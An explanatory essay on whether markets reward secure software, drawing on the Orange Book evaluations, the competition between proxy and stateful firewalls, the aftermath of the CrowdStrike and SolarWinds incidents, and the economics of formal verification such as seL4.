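OpenBSD, a free relative of Unix, has never attracted many users, but one of its programs runs almost everywhere. Theo de Raadt started the project in 1995. Its volunteers read the code looking for mistakes, and when they find one, they search the rest of the system for others like it. They also leave most network services off until the user turns them on.

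OpenBSD's developers release a new version about every six months, so their care does not make them slow to ship. They give up some features and running speed instead. In 2014 they removed Bluetooth support because the code was poor. In 2018 they turned off hyper-threading, a processor feature that makes many programs faster, because they feared it would leak secrets between programs. Someone who wants wireless headphones or the fastest possible server can reasonably choose Linux.

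In 1999 the developers released OpenSSH, which lets people control a distant computer over an encrypted connection. They based it on an early free version of SSH, a program whose author had since made the licence more restrictive. OpenSSH soon became a standard part of Linux and of Apple's computers, and Microsoft added it to Windows in 2018.

OpenSSH was easy to adopt because nobody had to give up anything else. A company could install it on its existing machines and keep all its applications. It worked with other makers' SSH programs, so users did not have to wait for colleagues to switch. The licence also let firms include it in their products for free.

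OpenBSD earned very little from this success. In early 2014, when companies around the world relied on OpenSSH, OpenBSD appealed for donations because it could not pay an electricity bill of about $20,000. Larger gifts followed, including some from Microsoft, but the firms that used OpenSSH had no obligation to pay.

The protection did not fully carry over to other systems either. In July 2024 the security company Qualys reported a flaw in OpenSSH that could let an attacker take over many Linux machines, and it found more than 14 million possibly vulnerable servers on the internet. OpenSSH could call a logging routine at a moment when the Linux version of that routine was unsafe. OpenBSD was not vulnerable because its developers had written a safe version of the routine in 2001.

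## Did buyers choose the more secure product?

In the two best-documented contests, most buyers chose the less secure product. High-security operating systems lost to ordinary ones in the 1980s, and the stricter of two kinds of firewall lost in the 1990s. Buyers' ignorance, the cause proposed in the lemons argument, cannot be the whole explanation, because the US government graded the operating systems and published the results. In both contests, the more secure products also lacked things that buyers needed for their work.

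### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s, several people could use a military computer at once, and some of them lacked clearance for the secrets it held. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* recounts that in 1972 an Air Force panel estimated the cost of not having a computer that could safely separate these users at $100 million a year. The panel expected the government to write specifications and contractors to meet them. Later in the decade Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, pushed instead for computer makers to build security into the products they sold to everyone, and for the government to grade those products.

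The National Security Agency (NSA) opened an evaluation centre in 1981. In August 1983 the centre released its criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover.

| Class | What a system needed | Evaluations passed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing | – |
| C1 | Ways for users to protect their files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | A login for each user, a record of what each one did, and no leftovers from deleted files in new ones | 32 |
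| B1 | Secrecy labels on files and users, with rules that users could not override | 28 |
| B2 | A documented structure based on a formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A protective core simple enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | The same features as B3, plus a computer-assisted proof that the design fitted the model | 4 |

The counts include new versions of products that had already passed, and a few databases and network devices. Even at A1, the proof covered only the design, not the program code.

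In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it. The rules that began at B1, called mandatory controls, stop an ordinary program from copying information out of a secret file into an unclassified one, whatever the owner wants. If a general runs a malicious program by mistake, the program cannot leak his secret files this way.

The centre's staff expected vendors to reach C2 quickly, treat B1 as "training wheels", and then build the B2, B3 and A1 systems that the military really wanted. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above.

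Even earning a C2 rating could mean choosing between security and running speed. IBM's RACF, a program that added access controls to mainframes, received only a C1 rating in 1984. People at the time attributed this to its failure to keep old data out of new files, a protection that IBM's engineers thought would slow the machine too much. A competing program, ACF2, had this protection and earned a C2 at about the same time. Despite its lower rating, RACF was still one of the most prominent products of its kind around 1990, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*.

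### Two systems built for the top grade

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. A security kernel is a core program that checks every attempt to access data, so that faults elsewhere in the system don't let anyone bypass the access rules. DEC had a research prototype running by 1984, but full tests with outside users did not begin until late 1989. The tests went very well, and the developers were confident that the system could earn an A1 rating. DEC cancelled the project in 1990 without bringing the system to market.

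*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that Lipner, the manager who made that decision, said the market was too small to make the product profitable. It ran on VAX models that were near the end of their life, and were slower and more expensive than DEC's newer machines. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, a common way to connect office computers, and potential users complained. US export rules for B3 and A1 systems would have obstructed sales even to close NATO allies. DEC was also about to offer a shared system when most users had moved to their own workstations. DEC had plans to deal with all these problems, but Lipner did not believe that sales would ever cover the cost.

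Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. Nobody can settle the disagreement now, because DEC cancelled the product before any customer could buy or reject it. DEC's care in building the system probably caused some of the product's problems. The hardware aged during the eight years of development, and the strict export rules applied because the system was so secure. But the move to workstations would have hurt a carelessly built time-sharing system just as much.

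In 1985, Honeywell's SCOMP, a small computer with its own security kernel, became the first system to achieve an A1 rating. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never recovered its costs. When the company prepared to move SCOMP to newer hardware, it asked its marketing staff how much larger the market would be with an A1 rating than with the lower B3 rating. They said 5 percent at best, so Honeywell gave up the formal proof needed for A1 and aimed for B3.

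This estimate is useful because A1 and B3 systems had the same features, so a customer who paid for A1 gained only assurance, meaning better evidence that the system worked as claimed. If the B3 version would bring in $10 million, the proof could add at most $500,000, and it would have to cost less than that to be worth doing. The 5 percent was a forecast, but Honeywell's staff had already tried to sell an A1 system. A descendant of SCOMP was still on sale in 2014, and none of the other high-security systems lasted that long.

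IBM gave up earlier. In the mid-1980s it built a B2 version of Xenix, a kind of Unix for personal computers. It then stopped selling it and gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a small company Walker had founded after he left the Pentagon.

### Why government buyers settled for less

High-security systems were meant for the government, yet the government rarely insisted on them. A committee of the National Academies looked at 30 invitations to bid from federal agencies around 1989. Five had no security requirements at all, and only 13 asked for access controls. Agencies sometimes dropped the requirements they did set. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because nobody sold one that met it. One person in the industry told MacKenzie and Pottinger that invitations to bid would imply strong security and that agencies would then waive or weaken the requirement.

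Vendors told the committee that customers often described the security features they would like, but never said they would refuse to buy a product without them. The first firm to introduce a secure product could charge extra for only a year or two before customers expected the same protection as standard.

Evaluation took so long that it made secure products less attractive. Around 1990 the NSA's centre finished about five evaluations a year, and staff with little experience of complex systems did many of them. One staff member told the committee, "We don't speed things up." Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, spent five years under evaluation before it received an A1 rating in 1991. Newer technology had often replaced a product by the time it was rated.

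MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Building and evaluating a secure system made it expensive and out of date, so buyers chose something cheaper and newer. With few buyers to share the cost, each copy became even more expensive.

Customers who needed security could also buy a product before anyone had graded it. The database company Sybase began work on a B1-level product in 1985 and released it in February 1990, before the NSA had finished the criteria for grading databases. The Air Force adopted it for a system that controlled its airlifts around the world. Sybase won that customer without a rating, so other vendors had little reason to wait for one.

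Some buyers had good reason to avoid the higher classes, because mandatory controls could make ordinary work very difficult. Suppose an officer reads a secret message and wants to answer "Yes, Tuesday" to a colleague without clearance. The system cannot determine whether the answer contains a secret, so it blocks the reply unless the officer declassifies it through a special procedure. A message system based on these rules was almost unusable when the Naval Research Laboratory tried it. Designers could exempt certain programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the guarantee the rules were supposed to provide.

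Commercial customers had even less use for such controls. A bank worries more that someone will alter its accounts than that a cashier will read a file above his clearance. Each Orange Book class combined a set of features with a level of assurance, so there was no class for a simple product with strong proof and no military labels. Critics in Europe thought this was a serious mistake. Combining the two also makes the Orange Book's failure harder to interpret, since customers who rejected a B2 system may have objected to its labels rather than the care that went into it. Honeywell's 5 percent is better evidence of how little buyers would pay for assurance alone.

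In 1987 a government committee ordered federal agencies and their contractors to run C2 systems by 1992 on any shared computer that held classified or sensitive information. The slogan was "C2 by '92". Products had passed 24 evaluations in the eight years to 1991, and passed 52 in the next seven, including 17 in 1994. The policy succeeded because C2 was less demanding than the higher grades. It required logins, access controls and records of use, but not security labels or formal proof. Most vendors submitted the standard operating system they sold to everyone, so agencies could hardly avoid buying an evaluated one.

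Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good. He credits it with making vendors more aware of security. The features required for C2 are common today, but he considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway.

With NetTop, the NSA later tried to make secure products more attractive by building them from technology people already wanted. In *NetTop Eight Years Later*, Meushaw and Simard, who worked on the project at the agency, write that users were plainly unwilling to pay a premium for higher assurance, and that the government market was too small to influence successful commercial vendors. NetTop therefore ran several copies of Windows on one PC, each inside software that imitated a separate computer. An analyst could use a secret network in one window and a top-secret network in another, with a barrier between them.

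NetTop offered a practical benefit to US Central Command, which after the attacks of September 2001 had to connect to so many allied networks that it was running out of space and power for the equipment. Users there liked NetTop, but the staff who maintained it were less enthusiastic, partly because the NSA had not arranged round-the-clock support. Formal approval took more than three and a half years from the start of the project, and other intelligence agencies then needed their own approval process. By 2008 two companies sold NetTop, but approval procedures and poor support had kept this more secure product from widespread use.

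### Two kinds of firewall

A firewall controls what passes between an organisation's network and the internet. Private companies bought most firewalls, and bought them specifically for security, so we might expect the more secure kind to have done better in this market.

Data crosses the internet in packets, each with a header that gives its origin, its destination and a port number showing which service it is for. A simple packet filter reads the header and applies fixed rules, such as "let in email but nothing else". A stateful packet filter also keeps track of connections, so it can open a port when a connection needs it and close it afterwards. An application proxy keeps separate connections to the computers inside and outside, so the two never connect directly, and it passes on only data that it can interpret and its rules allow.

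An employee might download a file using FTP, an old file transfer method. The employee's program connects to a distant server and sends a command to deliver the file to port 5000 at the employee's address. The server then opens a new connection back to that port.

A stateful filter watches for that command, reads the port number, and lets the server connect to port 5000 until the transfer ends. It does not interpret the rest of the exchange. With a proxy, the employee's program connects only to the firewall. The firewall checks each command against a short list of those its programmers consider safe, sends the permitted ones to the server over its own connection, and passes back the file.

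Marcus Ranum wrote one of the first FTP proxies around 1990. In comments published as TaoSecurity's *Marcus Ranum on Proxies, Deep Packet Inspection*, he recalled reading the FTP specification in horror because it contained so many commands he did not want outsiders to use. He also noticed that a client could tell a server to send data to someone else's machine, so he made his proxy refuse such requests. Attackers later looked for weaknesses in rarely used commands, but proxies often just returned "command not recognized".

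All this checking takes time, because a proxy has to maintain two connections for each one that a filter tracks and read the contents as well as the headers. It is less clear how much this mattered in practice. *Application Gateways and Stateful Inspection* (Avolio and Blask, 1998) reports that proxies could handle 75 to 100 megabits per second on the hardware of the day. Most organisations had an internet connection of 1.5 megabits per second or less, so a proxy could have kept up with a connection 50 times as fast. But Avolio and Blask worked for a company that sold proxies. Jody Brazil, who installed firewalls in those years and now runs a company that makes firewall management software, remembers speed as one of the main things buyers asked about. Brazil writes in *A Practical History of the Firewall* that demand for bandwidth was growing dramatically and that no customer would accept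 a bottleneck.

### How Check Point overtook Gauntlet

The leading proxy firewall was Gauntlet, made by Trusted Information Systems, the company that had taken over IBM's secure Xenix. Its main rival was a stateful filter sold by Check Point, an Israeli firm founded in 1993.

The World Wide Web created an opportunity for Check Point. Ranum, who led Gauntlet's development at the time, and his team needed four months to write a solid proxy for HTTP, the method browsers use to fetch web pages. In a post to a mailing list for firewall specialists, Ranum (2002) wrote that Check Point "ran away with the checkered flag" during those months. Check Point's customers could use the web immediately because its filter only had to let the traffic through.

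The delay was useful because, while working on the proxy, a team member found alarming holes in Mosaic, the popular browser of the day. When a user clicked on a certain kind of link, Mosaic pasted the address into a command and passed it to the operating system to run. Anyone who wrote a web page could therefore hide a command in the link. According to Ranum, people behind packet filters were exposed to these holes.

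This is one of the clearest examples of buyers punishing a vendor for late release. The two products competed for the same customers at the same time, and the extra months went into making web traffic safer. The evidence is mostly the recollection of the man who lost, though Check Point's method of supporting new services is consistent with it. To add support for Microsoft's video-calling program NetMeeting, a Check Point customer only had to enter a port number, whereas Gauntlet's engineers wrote a proxy for NetMeeting that could also control which people used it.

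New services kept appearing in the late 1990s, and many used barely documented protocols that their makers had invented. Brazil recalls that in nearly every customer trial, the firewall failed to handle something on the network. Customers with a stateful filter could often fix this by defining a new service, while those with a proxy might have to ask the vendor for help and wait. In his view, proxies lost to "pretty good security with limited business impacts".

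Ranum was much harsher, concluding that customers did not want security and that "they wanted convenience and the appearance of having tried." He said a stateful filter gave IT managers just enough protection to say they had made an effort. He found it ironic that the early proxies would have blocked many of the attacks troubling networks by 2005.

Another specialist on the mailing list, Mikael Olsson, suggested that the sheer number of protocols might explain the result. He pointed out that each new version of some essential program would break the proxy again. Ranum agreed that so many badly designed and secret protocols made packet filters almost a necessity. Even a secure firewall is not much use to a company if it stops the company from using its own database. So some of the customers Ranum criticised were making a sensible choice, given the products on offer. But they may not have understood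 that letting a database's traffic through did nothing to make the database safe.

Gauntlet was also built less carefully than its reputation suggested. In an earlier post to the same list, Ranum (2000) admitted that two of its proxies "desperately needed a code review and never got one". One was the HTTP proxy over which the company had lost those four months. It handled complicated text in ways that often produce buffer overflows, the error that Multics had guarded against. The team was always too busy to strengthen it.

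Market pressure also weakened Gauntlet. Early versions required people inside the company to set up their programs to work with the firewall. Version 3.0 removed this requirement because nobody was buying firewalls that users had to notice. Ranum thought security "took a big leap downward", since a malicious program inside the network no longer had to be written to work with the firewall to get out. Gauntlet's makers designed it carefully, but they hurried the code and later gave up part of the design to keep selling it.

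By the late 1990s, the proxies had fallen far behind in sales. Computerworld's *Hacker threats spur firewall growth says IDC* reports that Check Point had 23 percent of the firewall market, with revenue of $83 million, and Cisco, which also sold a stateful filter, had 19 percent. Axent, which sold a proxy called Raptor, had 7 percent, and Network Associates, which had bought Gauntlet's maker, had 6 percent.

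In January 1998, however, Avolio and Blask wrote that most firewalls in use on the internet were proxies, and that most of those used their company's software. They may well have been right, because the company gave away a basic proxy toolkit that more than 50,000 sites used. Like the people behind PostgreSQL and OpenSSH, the toolkit's makers could spread careful software widely without being paid for it.

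Check Point's lead kept growing for a few years. Check Point (2002) announced that it held 65 percent of the market for enterprise firewall and private-network software in 2001, up from 61 percent the year before. This market was narrower than the one in which it had 23 percent, so we cannot compare the figures directly.

Buyers did eventually pay for closer inspection. Gauntlet had offered it without the speed or range of services that customers expected, but as computers became faster, other vendors sold firewalls that identify the application behind each connection. One of these vendors, Palo Alto Networks, had 18.7 percent of the market for security appliances at the end of 2024, almost level with the leader, Fortinet, while Check Point had 7.5 percent, according to IDC (2025). That market includes other equipment, and these firms differ in many ways besides how deeply they inspect traffic.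 But closer inspection clearly no longer kept a firewall from selling well.

### Why a certificate may tell buyers little

If buyers cannot judge security themselves, an independent certificate should help the more careful vendor, but only if it is harder to get for an insecure product. Suppose a certificate costs $10,000 and brings in $50,000 of extra sales. If secure and insecure products can both pass, both vendors will buy it, and it won't help customers tell the products apart. But if an insecure product would need $100,000 of repairs to pass, only the secure product will carry the certificate, and customers can rely on it.

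Orange Book evaluations were hard to pass, but a rating could still mislead buyers. In 1996 Windows NT held a C2 rating that applied only if the computer had no network connection and its floppy-disk drives were disabled. Few offices used it that way, so a buyer who saw "C2" in an advertisement would have learned little about how secure their own networked computers were.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book and its European equivalent at the end of the 1990s. By 2014, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results. The scheme separates features from assurance, as the Orange Book's European critics had wanted. A vendor states what its product is meant to protect against and under what conditions, then chooses one of seven levels of assurance. A laboratory checks these claims as thoroughly as that level requires. A product can therefore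 receive a high level even if its vendor claims only modest protection.

The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives it a reason to pick a lenient one, as Anderson warned. The Orange Book had the opposite problem because its government evaluators had no need to please vendors and no reason to hurry. Vendors complained that evaluators invented new requirements as they went along and demanded design documents even for C2 systems. Some vendors hired contractors to write these documents only for the evaluators, and their own programmers did not use them.

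Neither scheme seems to have identified products that could withstand attack. In the late 1990s more people began looking for security flaws in commercial software, and Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better than others. Windows 2000 passed a Common Criteria evaluation in 2002, the same year Microsoft stopped work on Windows for ten weeks because its security was so poor. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and replaced them with narrow tests of particular features.

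If certificates do not separate good products from bad ones, buyers are right to ignore them, and a careful vendor gains little by paying for one. Demand for graded systems may have been weak partly because some buyers cared about security but doubted that the grade measured it.

Certificates can also attract dishonest sellers. The malicious websites in Edelman's study had bought a privacy seal from TRUSTe. He identified them with automated tests that checked whether a site spread unwanted software or sent spam to people who signed up. A seal helps an unknown, dishonest site far more than a well-known shop, which customers already trust, and TRUSTe's requirements were easy enough for both to meet. Edelman did not find this pattern with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which examined applicants more strictly and had approved far fewer sites.

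## What happens to a vendor whose software fails badly?

Buyers who cannot recognise careful software before they buy it can still leave a vendor whose product fails them. If enough of them leave, the sales a vendor keeps by being careful can justify the cost of that care. But CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and Microsoft kept most of their customers after some of the industry's most damaging failures. Customers did leave dBASE IV and Internet Explorer over faults that bothered them day after day, and Sonos missed its sales forecast because of faults of the same kind.

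### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, where one mistake can crash the whole machine. Attackers often change their methods, so CrowdStrike frequently sends small files that describe what to look for.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a file with a rule that used 21 pieces of information, but its program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted any value in that position, so they had not exposed the mistake. CrowdStrike's automatic checks also missed it, and the company sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

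CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to delete the file from each one by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. In the models of release timing, a vendor has more reason to be careful when someone must visit every device to repair it, but in this case the customers' own technicians made most of the visits.

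### How much business CrowdStrike lost

CrowdStrike sells subscriptions, so it tracks annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current contracts. It also publishes two measures of customer loyalty. Gross retention is the share of last year's recurring revenue that came from customers who have not left. Net retention is what last year's customers pay now as a percentage of what they paid then, counting those who left, cut back or bought more.

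NAND Research (2024) reported gross retention of 98 percent and net retention of 119 percent for CrowdStrike a few months before the outage. Gross retention was 97 percent by January 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025). The other figures are from CrowdStrike's annual reports.

| | Year to January 2024 | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net retention | 119% | 112% | 115% |
| Recurring revenue at year end | $3.44 billion | $4.24 billion | $5.25 billion |
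| Recurring revenue added | $876 million | $807 million | $1,011 million |
| Growth | 34% | 23% | 24% |

The drop in CrowdStrike's growth from 34 to 23 percent exaggerates the damage. If the company had added as much recurring revenue as it did the year before, growth would still have fallen to about 25 percent, because it was starting from a larger base.

Half-yearly figures give a better idea of the cost. In the six months to July 2024, which ended 12 days after the outage, CrowdStrike added 16 percent more recurring revenue than in the same period a year earlier. In the next six months it added $377 million, 25 percent less than the $505 million it had added a year earlier. The $128 million difference was about 3 percent of its total recurring revenue.

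CrowdStrike's gross retention can stay high while customers cut their spending, because it deducts only those who leave altogether. Suppose 100 customers each pay $100,000 a year. Three leave, ten halve their spending, and the other 87 spend 23 percent more. Gross retention is 97 percent, because the ten who cut back still count in full. Net retention is 112 percent, because the extra spending exceeds the losses.

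Contracts also delay departures. Most of CrowdStrike's customers sign up for more than a year. If every contract lasted two years and equal numbers ended each month, only half the customers could leave in any one year. Gross retention of 97 percent would then mean that 6 percent of those who could leave did. CrowdStrike also keeps counting an expired contract as recurring revenue while it negotiates a renewal.

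CrowdStrike also made concessions to keep customers. It lists discounts, additional products, professional services, flexible payment terms and longer subscriptions. If a customer paying $120,000 for a year gets three extra months at no charge, its annual rate falls to $96,000. That lowers net retention but not gross retention, so part of the fall in net retention came from the concessions that kept gross retention high.

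CrowdStrike warned that more customers might leave as their contracts ended, but there is no sign that many did. CrowdStrike (2025) reported adding $265 million of recurring revenue in the quarter to October 2025, 73 percent more than in the first full quarter after the outage. Its contracts generally last one to three years, so most customers could have left by July 2026. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that both retention rates were rising and that recurring revenue had reached $5.84 billion, up 25 percent in a year. secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), which summarizes a later filing, gives $6.26 billion for the end of October.

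Some of this growth had other causes. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, credited companies' need to protect their AI systems, and the company says it cannot measure the outage's effect precisely. But its rivals' results don't suggest that many customers left. SentinelOne, a smaller firm with a similar product, increased its recurring revenue by 32 percent in the year to July 2024 but by only 27 percent in the year to January 2025. Some customers may have gone to Microsoft, which does not publish separate figures for its competing product.

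CrowdStrike's direct costs were small compared with its customers' losses. It reported spending $39.7 million on legal fees, repairs and related costs in the quarter to April 2025. In the quarter to July 2026, recoveries such as insurance exceeded those costs by $14.5 million. Lawsuits over the outage could still add to its costs.

### Two security failures that few customers left over

By September 2019 Russian spies had broken into SolarWinds, which makes software for managing company networks. From early 2020 the company unknowingly sent out updates to its main product, Orion, that contained the spies' malicious code. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the spies used them to enter nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies before the breach became known in December 2020.

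SolarWinds lost a larger share of its existing business than CrowdStrike did. Its customers pay each year for maintenance, which includes updates and support. The renewal rate for maintenance fell from about 92 percent in 2020 to 88 percent in 2021, so the share lost rose by half. By 2023 the renewal rate had risen to the mid-90s. Revenue stayed at about $719 million in 2021 and 2022, then reached $797 million in 2024.

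Customers may renew for reasons other than satisfaction. A SolarWinds customer who stopped paying could usually keep running Orion, but without new patches, which would have been risky just after a breach. Some customers may also have reasoned that Russian intelligence could have broken into any supplier, and that SolarWinds would now be more careful than most.

Microsoft received an even harsher official verdict after a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed the breach before Microsoft did, using activity records that Microsoft charged extra for. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, reported that Microsoft could have avoided the errors behind the breach and that its security culture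 was "inadequate". The board suggested that Microsoft put off new features until security improved, citing Gates's 2002 memo.

Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by about 23 percent to $169 billion in the year to June 2025, about the same rate as the year before. That total covers many products, and demand for AI could have hidden some lost business. Still, the US government remained a major customer. A department that wanted to leave would have had to replace its email, logins and shared documents, and redo much of its staff's training.

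### Where sales did suffer

In the 1980s Ashton-Tate's dBASE was the leading database for personal computers, and thousands of consultants made a living writing programs in its language. Version IV came out months late, in October 1988, and was slow and full of bugs. Ashton-Tate took almost two years to release a properly repaired version. By one widely quoted estimate, dBASE's market share fell from 63 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 1989. The company began to lose money, and its competitor Borland bought it in 1991 for about $440 million.

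Consultants could leave dBASE without losing years of work because FoxBASE and Clipper used nearly the same language. Bugs were one reason to leave, but the rival products also ran programs much faster, and dBASE IV lacked a promised compiler that would have let developers sell programs that ran without dBASE. Ashton-Tate also angered the developers it depended on by suing the maker of FoxBASE and claiming to own the language.

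Internet Explorer lost users more slowly. Microsoft did little to improve the browser for several years after version 6 came out in 2001. Advertisements kept popping up in new windows, and malicious pages could install unwanted programs. In June 2004, after criminals used hacked websites to infect visitors' PCs, the US government's computer emergency team suggested using a different browser as one possible defence. Firefox 1.0 came out that November.

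WebSideStory put Internet Explorer's share in the United States at about 95 percent in mid-2004 and 89 percent in spring 2005. By late 2009, according to Net Applications, its worldwide share was about 63 percent and Firefox's was about 25 percent. Switching took a few minutes and cost nothing, and anyone who needed Internet Explorer for a particular website could keep both browsers.

Firefox was safer than Internet Explorer, and it could also open several pages in one window and let users add features. Google promoted Firefox, then launched its own browser, Chrome, in 2008. Microsoft added a pop-up blocker to Internet Explorer in 2004 and released a much-improved version in 2006, but the browser's market share kept falling. Either the repairs came too late or people had other reasons to leave. Microsoft lost little income directly because it gave the browser away with Windows.

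Sonos makes wireless speakers that people control with an app. In May 2024 it replaced the app with a new one that often failed to find the speakers and lacked alarms, sleep timers and other features of the old one. Sonos said it could not bring back the old app. It delayed two new products while engineers worked on repairs, which it expected to cost $20 million to $30 million. Its chief executive left in January 2025.

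Sonos's revenue fell by 8 percent in the year to September 2024, but the app probably caused only part of the fall.

| Six months | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to March 2024, before the new app | $866 million | −$111 million |
| April to September 2024, mostly after it | $653 million | −$26 million |

About four-fifths of the fall in Sonos's revenue came before the new app. The company had sold unusually many speakers during the pandemic, and demand was already weakening. It also launched its first headphones in the second half of the year, which made the app's damage look smaller. In the last three months of the year, revenue was down 16 percent.

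In May, Sonos still forecast revenue of $1.6 billion to $1.7 billion for the year, but it brought in $1.52 billion. That was about $130 million below the middle of the range, and management blamed much of the shortfall on the app. The forecast may have been too optimistic, so even this comparison does not isolate the app's effect. Most owners probably kept their speakers, which can cost thousands of dollars to replace, but they could still punish Sonos by not buying another one.

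### What share prices can tell us

Researchers have studied what happens to a vendor's share price when someone announces a flaw in its software. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, examined 147 announcements about 18 firms from 1999 to 2004.

Their method, called an event study, compares the share price with what it would probably have done anyway. Researchers first use earlier data to estimate how a firm's shares move with the whole market. If the firm's return on a given day is R and the market's is M, the abnormal return is

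R − (a + bM)

where a and b come from the earlier data. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2, so the shares usually move 1.2 times as far as the market. If the market rises 1 percent on the day of the announcement, we expect the shares to rise 1.2 percent. If they rise only 0.6 percent, the abnormal return is −0.6 percent.

A single announcement of a flaw is almost useless for measuring the effect on a vendor's share price, because shares move for many other reasons. If those other reasons typically move a share by 3 percent a day, the error in an average of 147 independent announcements is about 3/√147, or 0.25 percent. Telang and Wattal found an average fall of about 0.6 percent, more than twice that error. The fall was greater for small vendors, in competitive markets, when the flaw was severe and when no patch was ready.

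Not every study found a penalty. *Capital Market Reaction to Defective IT Products* (Hovav and D'Arcy, 2005) looked at vendors after computer viruses attacked their products, and found little sign that investors consistently marked down the vendors' shares.

Even a reliable fall of 0.6 percent is weak evidence that a vendor will lose customers. A share price reflects investors' guesses about all future profits, so it could fall because they expect repair bills or lawsuits, even if every customer stays. It could also hold steady while customers leave, if investors had already expected the product to have flaws.

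Investors can also be wrong. CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11 percent on the day of the outage and by more than a third within about two weeks. By the end of January 2025 they were about 16 percent above their price just before the outage. An estimate of customer losses based on the August 2024 price would have been far too pessimistic.

### Why customers left some vendors and not others

| Product | Difficulty of switching | Substitute available | What most users noticed | Time until the main repair |
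|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Falcon | High | Yes | Several very bad days | Minutes to withdraw the file, days to restart machines |
| SolarWinds Orion | High | Yes | Almost nothing | Days |
| Microsoft cloud email | Very high | Few | Nothing | Weeks |
| dBASE IV | Low for many developers | Yes | Frequent trouble | Almost two years |
| Internet Explorer 6 | Very low | Yes, from 2004 | Frequent trouble | Years |
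| Sonos app | High | Only with new speakers | Frequent trouble | Many months |

Switching costs help explain why CrowdStrike, SolarWinds and Microsoft kept their customers, and why dBASE and Internet Explorer lost theirs. Sonos fits less neatly, but it depended on people buying more speakers, so it could lose sales without losing users. Having an alternative was not enough to make customers leave, since CrowdStrike's customers stayed even though they could have replaced Falcon with several competing products.

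The outcomes fit how long users kept noticing the trouble better than they fit its cost. The CrowdStrike outage was far more expensive than a missing alarm on a speaker, but Falcon worked as before after a week or so. A manager who proposed replacing it would have had to accept months of disruption to avoid an event that might never happen again. A dBASE developer faced the same problems every morning and could get rid of them by switching. Two earlier cases match this pattern. Customers refused to pay for Oracle's unstable version 6, and Ford replaced its touchscreen software after years of complaints.

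Fast repair and short-lived trouble nearly always go together, so we cannot tell from these cases which matters more. Telang and Wattal found that share prices fell further when no patch was ready, which suggests that investors, at least, care about repair. Six famous cases are also a poor sample, especially when we already know how each ended. A fair test would list serious failures without regard to what happened to the vendors, then track the vendors' sales.

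If the pattern holds, customers give vendors a good reason to fix faults that people run into every day, but a much weaker reason to prevent a rare disaster. Precautions that would have stopped CrowdStrike's outage, such as sending each file to a small group of customers first, would have saved customers overall billions of dollars but saved CrowdStrike much less.

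## Where has formally verified software found paying customers?

Most of the money for formal verification has come from organisations that would pay for a failure themselves, such as a chip maker facing a recall or a transport authority running driverless trains. Few vendors of packaged software have used it on their products. By late 2026 AI had made proofs much quicker to write, which removes only one of the reasons for their reluctance.

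### What a proof covers

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it is only as useful as the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating system kernel from a research group in Sydney. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* how they proved it correct. They wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to each request, then a more detailed one that included its data structures, and finally the program in C. They proved that for every possible request, including malicious ones, each step the C program takes matches a step the abstract specification allows. The kernel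 therefore cannot crash, run forever on one request or suffer a buffer overflow.

The seL4 proof assumed that the processor and the compiler worked correctly, and it left out 600 lines of assembly language and about 1,200 lines of code that start the machine. It also did not cover the programs that run on top of the kernel, so an infusion pump that uses seL4 could still give a patient the wrong dose.

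Attackers can also use behaviour that the specification leaves out. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe such a leak, which troubled designers of military systems. A program that can read secrets opens an unclassified file, which stops other programs from changing the file while it is open. A program without clearance keeps trying to change it. The first program can send the second a secret, one bit at a time, by either opening the file or leaving it alone, without breaking any rule about who may read what.

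Proof works very well within its limits. The seL4 project's website quotes researchers who spent about six years of processor time looking for programs that CompCert, a verified C compiler, would translate wrongly. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which their tool could not find such errors.

### What proof cost when people wrote it

MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate, based on the Encrypted Packet Interface, that highly trained specialists could verify 2 to 6 lines of code per working day. The Interface was an early security program of more than 4,000 lines, so at that rate one person would have needed three to nine years to verify it. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills. This is why the Orange Book required proof only of a system's design, even for the top grade, which SCOMP earned and the VAX security kernel was intended to earn.

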